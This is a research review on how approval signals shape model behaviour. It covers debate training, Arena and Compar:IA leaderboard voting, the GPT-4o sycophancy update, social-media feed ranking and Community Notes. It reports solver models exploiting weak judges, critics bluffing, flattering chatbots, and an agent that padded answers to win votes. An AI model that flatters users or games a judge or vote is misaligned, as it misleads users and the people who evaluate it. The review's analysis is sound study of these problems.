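Training through debate can also fail even when no model exploits the judge. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried a more elaborate version in which one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and another estimates the probability that each is true. Neither model learned much. The estimates were right only about 60% of the time throughout training, and the smaller claims often had little to do with the original one. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach. But their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, so the task may have been too hard for them.

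### An extra round for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver exploited this judge very quickly. A critique slowed the decline in reliability, and a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the solver was nearly as accurate as when the normal judge read only a solution and a critique. A rebuttal had not helped the normal judge.

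The arguments were not very honest. The critic often bluffed about errors that weren't there, and the solver's rebuttals relied on emphasis and accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when the debate included a rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues found that extra rounds made no difference to judges when the debaters were not being trained, so a rebuttal may become useful only once a critic has learned to bluff.

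In Arcadia Alignment's simulation, adding a rebuttal round to the debate raised accuracy on coding problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

### From mathematics to advice

A math problem has one right answer, and a judge who doubts a critique can redo the disputed step. The method can extend to other subjects if something besides the judge's opinion settles the dispute. In *RLAC*, a model wrote short biographies and a critic picked out one claim that was probably false. An automated checker then looked up the claim in Wikipedia. The critic was rewarded if the claim was false, and the writer was rewarded otherwise. For an 8-billion-parameter model writing eight-sentence biographies, this training raised the share of correct facts from 65% to 89%, while training on an ordinary reward model raised it to 72%.

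The improvement depended on the checker. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones in a test with a smaller model, accuracy ended slightly below where it had started. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that even a few wrong verdicts can lead to a large error in what a model learns.

No such checker exists for most advice. If someone asks whether to apologize to a friend, a critic can point out that the answer ignores the friend's side. But a critic rewarded for every answer it defeats will also accuse balanced advice of leaving something out, and the judge can't look up whether the critic is right. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to have much more trouble telling sound reasoning from flattering or merely plausible arguments on such questions.

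The solver might also learn to give advice that is hard to criticize because it contains little information. The biographies showed a hint of this. Writers trained against a fixed critic had a slightly higher share of correct facts than those trained against a learning critic (82.5% vs. 81.7%), but included fewer correct facts per biography (about 18 instead of 22).

One advantage of debate training for personal questions is that the developer can choose a judge with no stake in the quarrel. This helps only if the judge's own training hasn't taught it to side with users.

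Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to try debate on tasks without clear answers. They suggest measuring the results with a more powerful AI judge that isn't used in training. If that judge also prefers agreeable advice, a solver that learned to flatter would appear to have improved.

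## Leaderboard votes and product tests of deployed chatbots

Unlike judges in debate experiments, people who rate deployed chatbots rarely have an opponent to point out the errors in an answer. But they ask their own questions, they have cast millions of votes, and developers use their ratings to decide which models to release.

### How Arena ranks models

Arena, known for a time as LMArena, hides the names of the two models until the visitor votes, so a model's reputation can't sway the vote unless the visitor recognizes its style. Visitors write their own prompts and can continue the conversation before voting. They can choose a winner, a tie, or "both are bad".

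Some chatbots face stronger opponents than others, so a simple win rate would be unfair. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes to estimate a score for each chatbot, then rescales the scores into ratings so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A chatbot with a 100-point lead should beat the lower-rated one about 64% of the time, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%. Because the ratings measure voters' approval, a correct answer raises a chatbot's rating only if voters prefer that answer.

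Arena also tries to separate what a model says from how it presents it. This adjustment, called style control, adds four terms to the formula:

log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here a and b are the hidden scores, and each z measures how much the two answers differ in length, headers, list items or bold text. For length, z is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Arena estimates the weights γ and the scores together from the votes.

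*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weight for length was 0.249 in 2024 and the other three weights were between 0.01 and 0.04. Suppose a model wins 60% of its contests with a rival, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the rival's. Its log-odds of winning are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Subtracting 0.25 for length leaves 0.16, so style control would predict a win rate of 54% against answers of equal length.

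LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, found that controlling for style changed the ranking noticeably. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Style control has been Arena's default since May 2025.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and the positivity of an answer's tone. This brings it closer to a control for flattery, but a model can agree with a false belief in a neutral tone. Arena also acknowledges that positive answers may simply be better.

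### What wins votes

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes about 137,000 votes cast on Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, comparing 116 models. It leaves out ties and estimates how much each feature of an answer's presentation changed its odds of winning, after accounting for which models wrote the two answers.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in odds, formatting features only | Change in odds, with length and language added |
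|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| List items | +6.6% | +1.7% (may be chance) |
| Emojis | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Length | not included | +8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | not included | +16.8% |

These effects are modest. An 11% rise in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. The identities of the two models and the formatting of their answers predicted 63.5% of the votes, and adding length and language raised this only to 64.2%. These features don't capture whatever decides the remaining votes, which could be substance, taste or carelessness.

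Length seemed to matter more in RSI Arena, an experiment with its own voting site. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each turn the same unfinished NVIDIA model into a chatbot, then asked people at a conference and online to compare the chatbots' answers. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

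However, the 72% figure doesn't account for which model wrote the longer answer, and the better models tended to write more. Once the researchers adjusted for the models and for formatting, an extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by about 18%. With so few votes, that increase could be due to chance.

### Where votes and correctness agree

On both sites, models that did better on tests of ability also tended to win more votes. The table shows rank correlations between the models' test scores and their ratings, without style control. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

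| Test | RSI Arena | Compar:IA |
|---|---|---|
| Overall measure of capability | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Advanced mathematics | 0.10 and −0.30 | 0.70 |

The smaller figures are unreliable. RSI Arena had only ten models, so a correlation below about 0.65 could be due to chance, and the last two Compar:IA figures come from 12 and 13 models. But the agreement with GPQA, a set of science questions with an answer key, suggests that votes reward more than presentation.

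In RSI Arena, math scores tracked the votes poorly, partly because of one model that had trained on long chains of reasoning. It scored highest on AIME, a math competition for high school students, but placed eighth of ten in the arena. In conversation, it sometimes ran out of space before it reached an answer, which left people with a short or forced reply.

Honesty scores matched the votes less closely. NVIDIA's finished version of the model, which Huang and colleagues included for comparison, had the highest rating when calculated without style control, but nine of the ten agents' models scored higher on the MASK honesty test. Those scores may overstate how honest the agents' models are, since the unfinished model also did well on MASK because it seldom answered coherently.

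These correlations compare whole models, not individual answers. A model that knows more may also write more clearly, and people may vote for it because of the writing. Measuring how often voters pick a true answer over a false one requires grading the answers in each contest.

Surge AI graded 500 Arena votes and claims that its staff disagreed with 52% of them. In one contest, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one has 117, so any voter could have caught the error with some arithmetic.

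Surge AI sells human evaluations that compete with Arena's. Its 52% disagreement rate isn't an error rate, since some disagreements may concern taste, or a tie where Surge AI's staff preferred one answer. The company's claim that voters skim for two seconds can't be true of all voters. In RSI Arena, people passed 100 of 102 checks in which one answer was off-topic. Those voters may have been unusually attentive, as many were at a conference on language models. Even so, the researchers discarded nearly a quarter of the votes, including those that people cast too quickly to have read both answers.

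### Is style a bias or a sign of quality?

Voters may favor bold text and lists because these make an answer look good, or because better answers tend to be better organized. Style control removes a bias in the first case but discounts part of an answer's quality in the second.

If style were mainly a bias, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to the results of tests with answer keys. Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting for formatting instead lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks they used, though each drop was small enough to be due to chance. Adjusting for length and language as well lowered the correlation with the overall measure of capability from 0.72 to 0.64, which could also be due to chance.

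On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The researchers had no matching capability scores for either model, so the comparison with benchmarks can't show whether these most dramatic changes made the ranking more accurate. They would look like a correction only to someone who already thinks GPT-5.3 is the stronger model.

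The preference for longer answers looks at least partly reasonable. On Compar:IA, an extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among short answers but by 6.3% among long ones. We would expect this if voters want complete answers and care little for padding. In RSI Arena, about a fifth of the lowest-rated model's answers were under 150 characters, and many people probably found them too brief to be useful.

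Bold text seems more likely to win votes through appearance alone. In the full analysis, it raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange and by 3.1% when they voted after several, while the advantage of varied vocabulary hardly changed. People may rely less on visual cues once they have seen more of a model's work. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who voted later may have differed from the others from the start.

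More votes of the same kind won't settle this. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend randomly showing people the same content with or without formatting, and meanwhile publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. Neither that experiment nor style control would account for false claims made in an assertive tone, which Hosking and colleagues found especially hard for raters to catch.

### Voters with rising standards

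Voters have changed over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed the same. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. In 14 pairs that people compared often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

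The same voters became harsher over time, and people who first voted in 2024 were harsher from the start than those who began in 2023. The prompts, the interface and the mix of languages didn't explain the change. People had probably become used to better models elsewhere.

Voters can raise their standards without getting better at recognizing the truth. They could reject more answers because they notice more errors, which would raise d in the contest model, or because they expect more from answers they understand no better than before. If they were noticing more errors, we might expect the stronger model in each pair to win more often, but its share of decisive votes did not change in 2024.

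Rankings are more trustworthy over time than absolute ratings. If a developer tracks thumbs-down clicks from month to month, an unchanged chatbot could appear to get worse. Testing two versions on different users at the same time avoids this problem.

### Competing for votes

In April 2025, Meta reached second place on Arena with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model fell to fifth when the ranking controlled for style. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's contests, in which it consistently gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. The version Meta released to the public later placed 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

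Arena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules had not specifically forbidden custom versions and that Meta had labeled this one "experimental". The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had used different models for different benchmarks and that "results were fudged a little bit".

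The gap between second and 32nd place suggests that a developer can gain much more approval by tuning a model for voters. Length and formatting explain only part of the gap, since style control lowered the tuned version by only three places. The rest might come from a more engaging tone or from more helpful answers, but how much each contributed can't be determined from the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private model versions on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Arena published a score only for models that became public, so a developer could test many versions and release the one that scored highest. Researchers at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, led the study, and Arena has a commercial interest in defending its rankings.

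Testing many versions of a model raises the highest score through luck alone. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. If 27 versions were equally good and had margins of that size, the highest-scoring one would on average be rated about 20 points too high. Arena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and notes that it fades as new people vote. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from their simulations, about 100 points in one passage and 50 in another. Arena objects that these gains depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ.

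Unlike a lucky score, a real difference in appeal lasts. Arena argues that any substantial lasting gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. That is true if "better" means that more people vote for it. If one of the 27 versions is more accurate and another is more charming, this process could select either.

Training on Arena's data raises the same question. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts that resembles Arena's. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena supplied 70% of the mixture. Other tests showed limited benefits. As Arena points out, an AI judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how real voters would have responded.

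Huang and colleagues tested the effect of real people's votes. After the first round of RSI Arena, they gave each agent the contests its model had played (213 to 276 per model), including the votes, and three more days for training. They used NVIDIA's unchanged version as the baseline.

Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's version in style-controlled ratings, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. Their ability improved much less, closing a median of only 2% of the benchmark gap between the unfinished model and NVIDIA's version. Models that gained more approval did not tend to gain more ability; the correlation between the two changes was −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models. The correlation between the ratings themselves and benchmark progress fell from 0.72 before this round to 0.30 after it.

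One agent decided that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its model's instructions and training data to produce longer answers. The previously last-place model, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from a median of 61 to 508 tokens per answer and gained 172 points on NVIDIA's version. But another model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length, and the top agent's model kept its place with much shorter answers than before.

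The votes also didn't make the models generally less honest. Honesty scores on MASK rose for six of the ten models. The model with the largest gain, from 63.0 to 79.3, also became much more willing to help with harmful requests. It scored lower on the benchmarks, mostly because it stopped answering in the expected format. Each agent ran only once, and all had extra time as well as votes, so we can't attribute any one of these changes to the votes.

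### The GPT-4o update

Arena's voters spend a few minutes with models they may never use again. Developers can also use ratings from their own users to select a model, and the best-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, made changes to memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

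*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the selection in more detail. The New York Times article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave these to some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day.

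The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this impression, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI decided to trust the users' approval and released the update.

1. On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began the rollout, and it finished the next day.
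2. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".
3. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery.
4. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

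The test users and the public may have disagreed because a product test averages everyone's reactions, while public criticism comes from the people who complain. In an average, a mild preference among many people can outweigh strong dislike among a few. If one user in 10,000 disliked the flattery enough to complain in public, a test with 100,000 people would produce ten complaints. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so after the release the same rate would produce 50,000.

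People also judged the flattery differently when it was aimed at someone else. Many critics were reacting to screenshots of other people's conversations, or had deliberately given ChatGPT a bad idea to test it. They knew the praise was undeserved and had no reason to enjoy it. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that separate raters would reduce sycophancy, though critics who speak up aren't a representative sample of such raters.

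The episode is therefore evidence for both sides. The more flattering model beat the other candidates on several measures of approval, including return visits, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because of public complaints. The candidates also differed in other ways, and OpenAI has not published a comparison in which only the flattery varied. People may have returned to HH for its better memory or more recent knowledge and only tolerated the praise.

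The correction was also incomplete. Public complaints led OpenAI to remove the flattery that people found ridiculous, but the version it restored, a late-March one called GG, was still sycophantic in less obvious ways. Sam Altman, the company's CEO, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

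### Long-term satisfaction

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help when users eventually discover that an answer was wrong. But HH had also done well on daily return visits, and people didn't tire of a sycophantic AI in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. A longer-term measure can still record only whether people like the product.

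Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They write that in the spring and summer of 2025, some users who got constant agreement returned daily for many hours. A company that measured satisfaction by return visits would have counted these users as especially satisfied. The cases don't show how often such harm occurs, or how many of the people would have had a crisis anyway.

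OpenAI's other promises did not rely on user approval. It said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat behavior problems in a model as a reason to block the release, even when user tests looked good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and give more weight to expert testers' judgment.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and more likely to challenge delusional beliefs. Many users protested that it was cold, and some felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon made GPT-4o available again, as Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) recounts.

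Within four months, public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw a flattering model and then to bring back an agreeable one. We don't know what most users thought in either case. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Few people change a default setting, so many more may have liked GPT-4o without seeking it out. Still, its defenders and the critics of the April update were probably both small and unusually vocal groups.

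The protests also don't show that people missed being misled, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in tone, abilities and safety measures as well as in how much it agreed with users. Some people complained about lost functions, and others had grown attached to GPT-4o's personality. If the protesters mainly missed the warmth, as the experiments by Rathje and colleagues suggest, a warmer GPT-5 that disagreed just as readily might have satisfied many of them.

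Competition made the protests harder to ignore. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI let customers choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly", which may satisfy different tastes without making the default more flattering. But it also lets the people most drawn to flattery choose the version most likely to provide it.

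### What the laboratories measure

By 2026, developers were measuring sycophancy in real conversations. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic reported using an automated classifier that checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behavior in 9% of conversations about personal guidance overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

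People rarely find out whether advice about religion or a partner was right, so the pattern fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's prediction that sources will agree with their audience when the audience is unlikely to learn the truth. But it doesn't show that approval caused the difference. Users may state their own beliefs more often on these subjects, which gives the model more to agree with, and a classifier may be less accurate at distinguishing tact from sycophancy.

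User feedback can also help developers find factual errors. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it reported that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and 52.5% fewer on prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Flagging an error gives the developer much more useful information than clicking thumbs-down, but users can only flag errors they notice.

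The new model also used less of the formatting that made casual advice look cluttered, although voters on public leaderboards tend to reward formatting. It drew more on users' past chats, uploaded files and, if they had connected it, their email. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

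## Evidence from recommender systems

Social media companies were ranking posts by audience response long before chatbots became popular, and researchers have compared the resulting feeds with alternatives. Most of these experiments measure anger, political attitudes or the reputation of a post's source, and few check whether individual posts are true.

### How a feed ranks posts

Most large platforms rank content mainly by engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes this method, drawing on public and leaked documents and a workshop with people from seven platforms.

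1. The platform collects posts it could show a user, from accounts the user follows and often from others.
2. For each post, it predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply, share it, linger on it and so on.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results into a score and makes further adjustments, often hundreds of them.
4. It shows the highest-scoring posts first.

In a made-up example, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. An accurate report has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. A false and infuriating claim has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 and appears first. The false claim would still appear first if every reply called it false.

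This kind of ranking keeps people on the platform. Twitter left some users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer posts per day than other users.

### False news on Twitter

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), the best-known study of the subject, examined about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017. Each chain began with a tweet about a story that at least one of six fact-checking organizations had investigated. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, after adjusting for how active, established and widely followed the original tweeter was. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

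If a false story had a 70% advantage at every step, then after five steps it would have about 14 times (1.7⁵) as many new retweets as a true story that started with the same number.

Novelty may explain part of the false stories' advantage, since someone who invents a story can make it as surprising as they like. The false stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

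The study mostly shows what people chose to pass on, because Twitter didn't start ranking by predicted engagement until 2016. Bots don't explain the result, since they spread true and false stories about equally. But people may retweet a story without believing it.

Fact-checkers also tend to investigate doubtful claims, so the sample leaves out true news that nobody questioned. To test whether the fact-checkers' choices mattered, the researchers had three students check 13,240 other chains that no fact-checking organization had covered. The pattern was nearly identical, but these were also rumors, so the study can't show that falsehoods spread faster than everyday news. True stories were also more likely than false ones to start more than 1,000 separate chains, and comparing individual chains leaves out that part of their reach.

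### Watching users or asking them

A platform can learn what users want by watching what they do or by asking them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared these two methods with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see.

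Tweets in Twitter's engagement-ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). People said they wanted to see the engagement feed's tweets very slightly more than the chronological feed's overall (by 0.06), but its political tweets less (by 0.18).

The feed built from people's stated wishes was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It also contained less hostility toward the reader's own side and about as much toward the other. Asking people what they wanted therefore reduced anger but may have favored tweets they agreed with.

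Chatbot ratings are more like these stated wishes than like engagement, since a user who clicks thumbs-up is judging the answer. If the comparison holds, developers who train on ratings should worry more about answers that agree with users than about answers that provoke outrage.

The third feed had only about 20 tweets to draw on, and engagement ranking had picked half of them, so polite tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties between tweets that users wanted equally by favoring the less hostile ones, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. The researchers did not check any of the tweets for accuracy.

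### When the algorithm showed fewer untrustworthy sources

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 70% higher in the chronological feed on Facebook and 20% higher on Instagram. If ranking by engagement favored falsehoods, the chronological feeds should have contained less of this content. Users with chronological feeds also spent less time on both platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content.

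But Facebook's feed ranked posts using scores for the quality of a post or its source as well as engagement, and Meta strengthened such measures during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a separate dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in that period.

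A rough calculation suggests that these changes explain only part of the result. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which means the chronological feed's share was about 70% higher. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, without them it would still have been about 22% lower than the chronological feed's (1 − 0.591/0.76). The true figure could be quite different, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the experiment began before the election.

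The experiment shows that an engagement feed with quality controls can contain less untrustworthy content than a chronological one, but it doesn't show the effect of ranking by engagement alone. A chronological feed also isn't neutral, because it gives the most space to accounts that post most often.

In a companion study of 23,000 Facebook users, Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random group. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Resharing is the kind of human selection that Vosoughi and colleagues studied.

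### Newer feed experiments

Most participants in the Meta experiment were already used to an algorithmic feed, so the experiment tested the effect of switching the algorithm off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of switching it on. They assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023.

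People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more than those who stayed, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction, likely because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. The Meta experiment therefore doesn't show that feeds have no influence on attitudes.

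Posts in X's algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organizations' posts appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, and political activists' posts appeared 27% more often. This shift may well have made the feed less accurate, but the researchers didn't check whether the posts were accurate. They also can't tell how much of the shift came from ranking by engagement and how much from other choices by the platform.

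In 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts down in people's X feeds, which slightly reduced those users' dislike of the other party within ten days. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. The new rankings reduced hostility between parties by only 0.027 standard deviations on average. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X, suggesting that X's own ranking did not maximize time on the site.

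One of the five rankings added posts from 95 credible news sources, which made up as much as 15% of the feed. This slightly lowered people's ratings of their experience on the platforms, by 0.068 standard deviations, and did not measurably improve their scores on a test of news knowledge. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

### Surveys and quality scores

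Platforms have also changed what they reward. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how likely users were to say a post was worth their time. Views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Platforms can survey only a small sample of users, so they have to predict most answers. At one platform, the correlation between predicted and real answers was only about 0.2.

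The wording of the survey question matters too. Former Facebook employees say the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey helped partly because Facebook had looked for a question that would favor accuracy. Asking people whether they liked a post might not have favored it.

Quality scores, which don't depend on who is viewing the post, can come from paid raters, automated classifiers or fixed rules. Cunningham and colleagues collected several cases in which users' first response to a change differed from their later one.

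| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube rewards viewing time as well as clicks | Fewer clicks | More users keep coming back |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Viewing time down 0.5% after three weeks | Viewing time up after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality scores for a test group | Views up about 0.4% after one month | Activity down after two years |

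Platforms typically test a change for a week or two before deciding whether to launch it. In all three cases, a test that short could have led the company to the wrong decision. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it relied on short-term feedback about GPT-4o.

But these cases mainly involve clickbait and pages full of advertisements, which resemble the tricks in the model by Immorlica and colleagues. Users can tell when an article doesn't deliver what its headline promised, but they may never find out that a pleasing claim was false. The researchers also favor using more of these signals, and companies may be more willing to discuss changes that worked.

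A platform can greatly change what people see by using source quality. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70%. The reduction had no measurable effect on attitudes and beliefs, even among people who had seen a lot of this content. The average user had seen little of it before the experiment.

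### How Community Notes works

Community Notes, which Twitter launched in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, lets users write short corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm, which predicts each rating (1 for helpful, 0 for unhelpful) as

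predicted rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings. The algorithm estimates the viewpoints that best explain who agreed with whom, using no data on anyone's politics. The note's score is the approval that those viewpoints don't explain, and the note appears if the score is at least 0.40.

Suppose μ is 0.3, the two camps have viewpoints of −1 and +1, and all raters are equally lenient, so the leniency term is zero.

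| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| First camp: helpful ratings | 90 of 90 | 40 of 50 |
| Second camp: helpful ratings | 1 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| Overall approval | 91% | 80% |
| Note's score | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

For note A, the first camp's ratings require 0.3 + score − viewpoint = 1, and the second camp's require 0.3 + score + viewpoint = 0.1. Solving the two equations gives a score of 0.25 and a viewpoint of −0.45. Both camps like note B equally, so its score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful, would have shown note A and hidden note B.

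The real algorithm also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for a note's score as for viewpoints, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoints where it can. If the penalty applies to each rating and nothing else changes, the two scores drop to about 0.20 and 0.43, which doesn't change the results.

After a first pass, the algorithm drops raters whose early ratings matched the eventual result less than 66% of the time, along with people who wrote too many unhelpful notes. These filters removed about half of all raters. They keep out careless and malicious people, but they could also remove someone who was right when most others were wrong.

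### Accuracy, speed and coverage

Agreement between opponents is still a form of approval. It can cancel out opposite biases, as in the model by Collina and colleagues, but it can't correct an error that both sides share.

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter found that people who saw a note the algorithm had chosen were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet's main claim. In a separate test, people who saw notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. These results show the notes were convincing, but a convincing false note could have had the same effect.

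Allen and colleagues provided more direct evidence in JAMA in 2024, reporting that about 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were accurate. Notes on political subjects may be less accurate. Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with a similar system. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) reviewed the system's notes from that year's midterm elections and reported that some didn't check a fact.

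Speed is a bigger weakness, because a note has to wait for ratings from both camps. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a dataset paper, reports that notes often appear after a post has already received much of its engagement. If 80% of the sharing happens before a note appears, and the note reduces later sharing by 30%, it prevents only 6% of the total. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes how a note can also disappear later if new ratings end the agreement between the camps.

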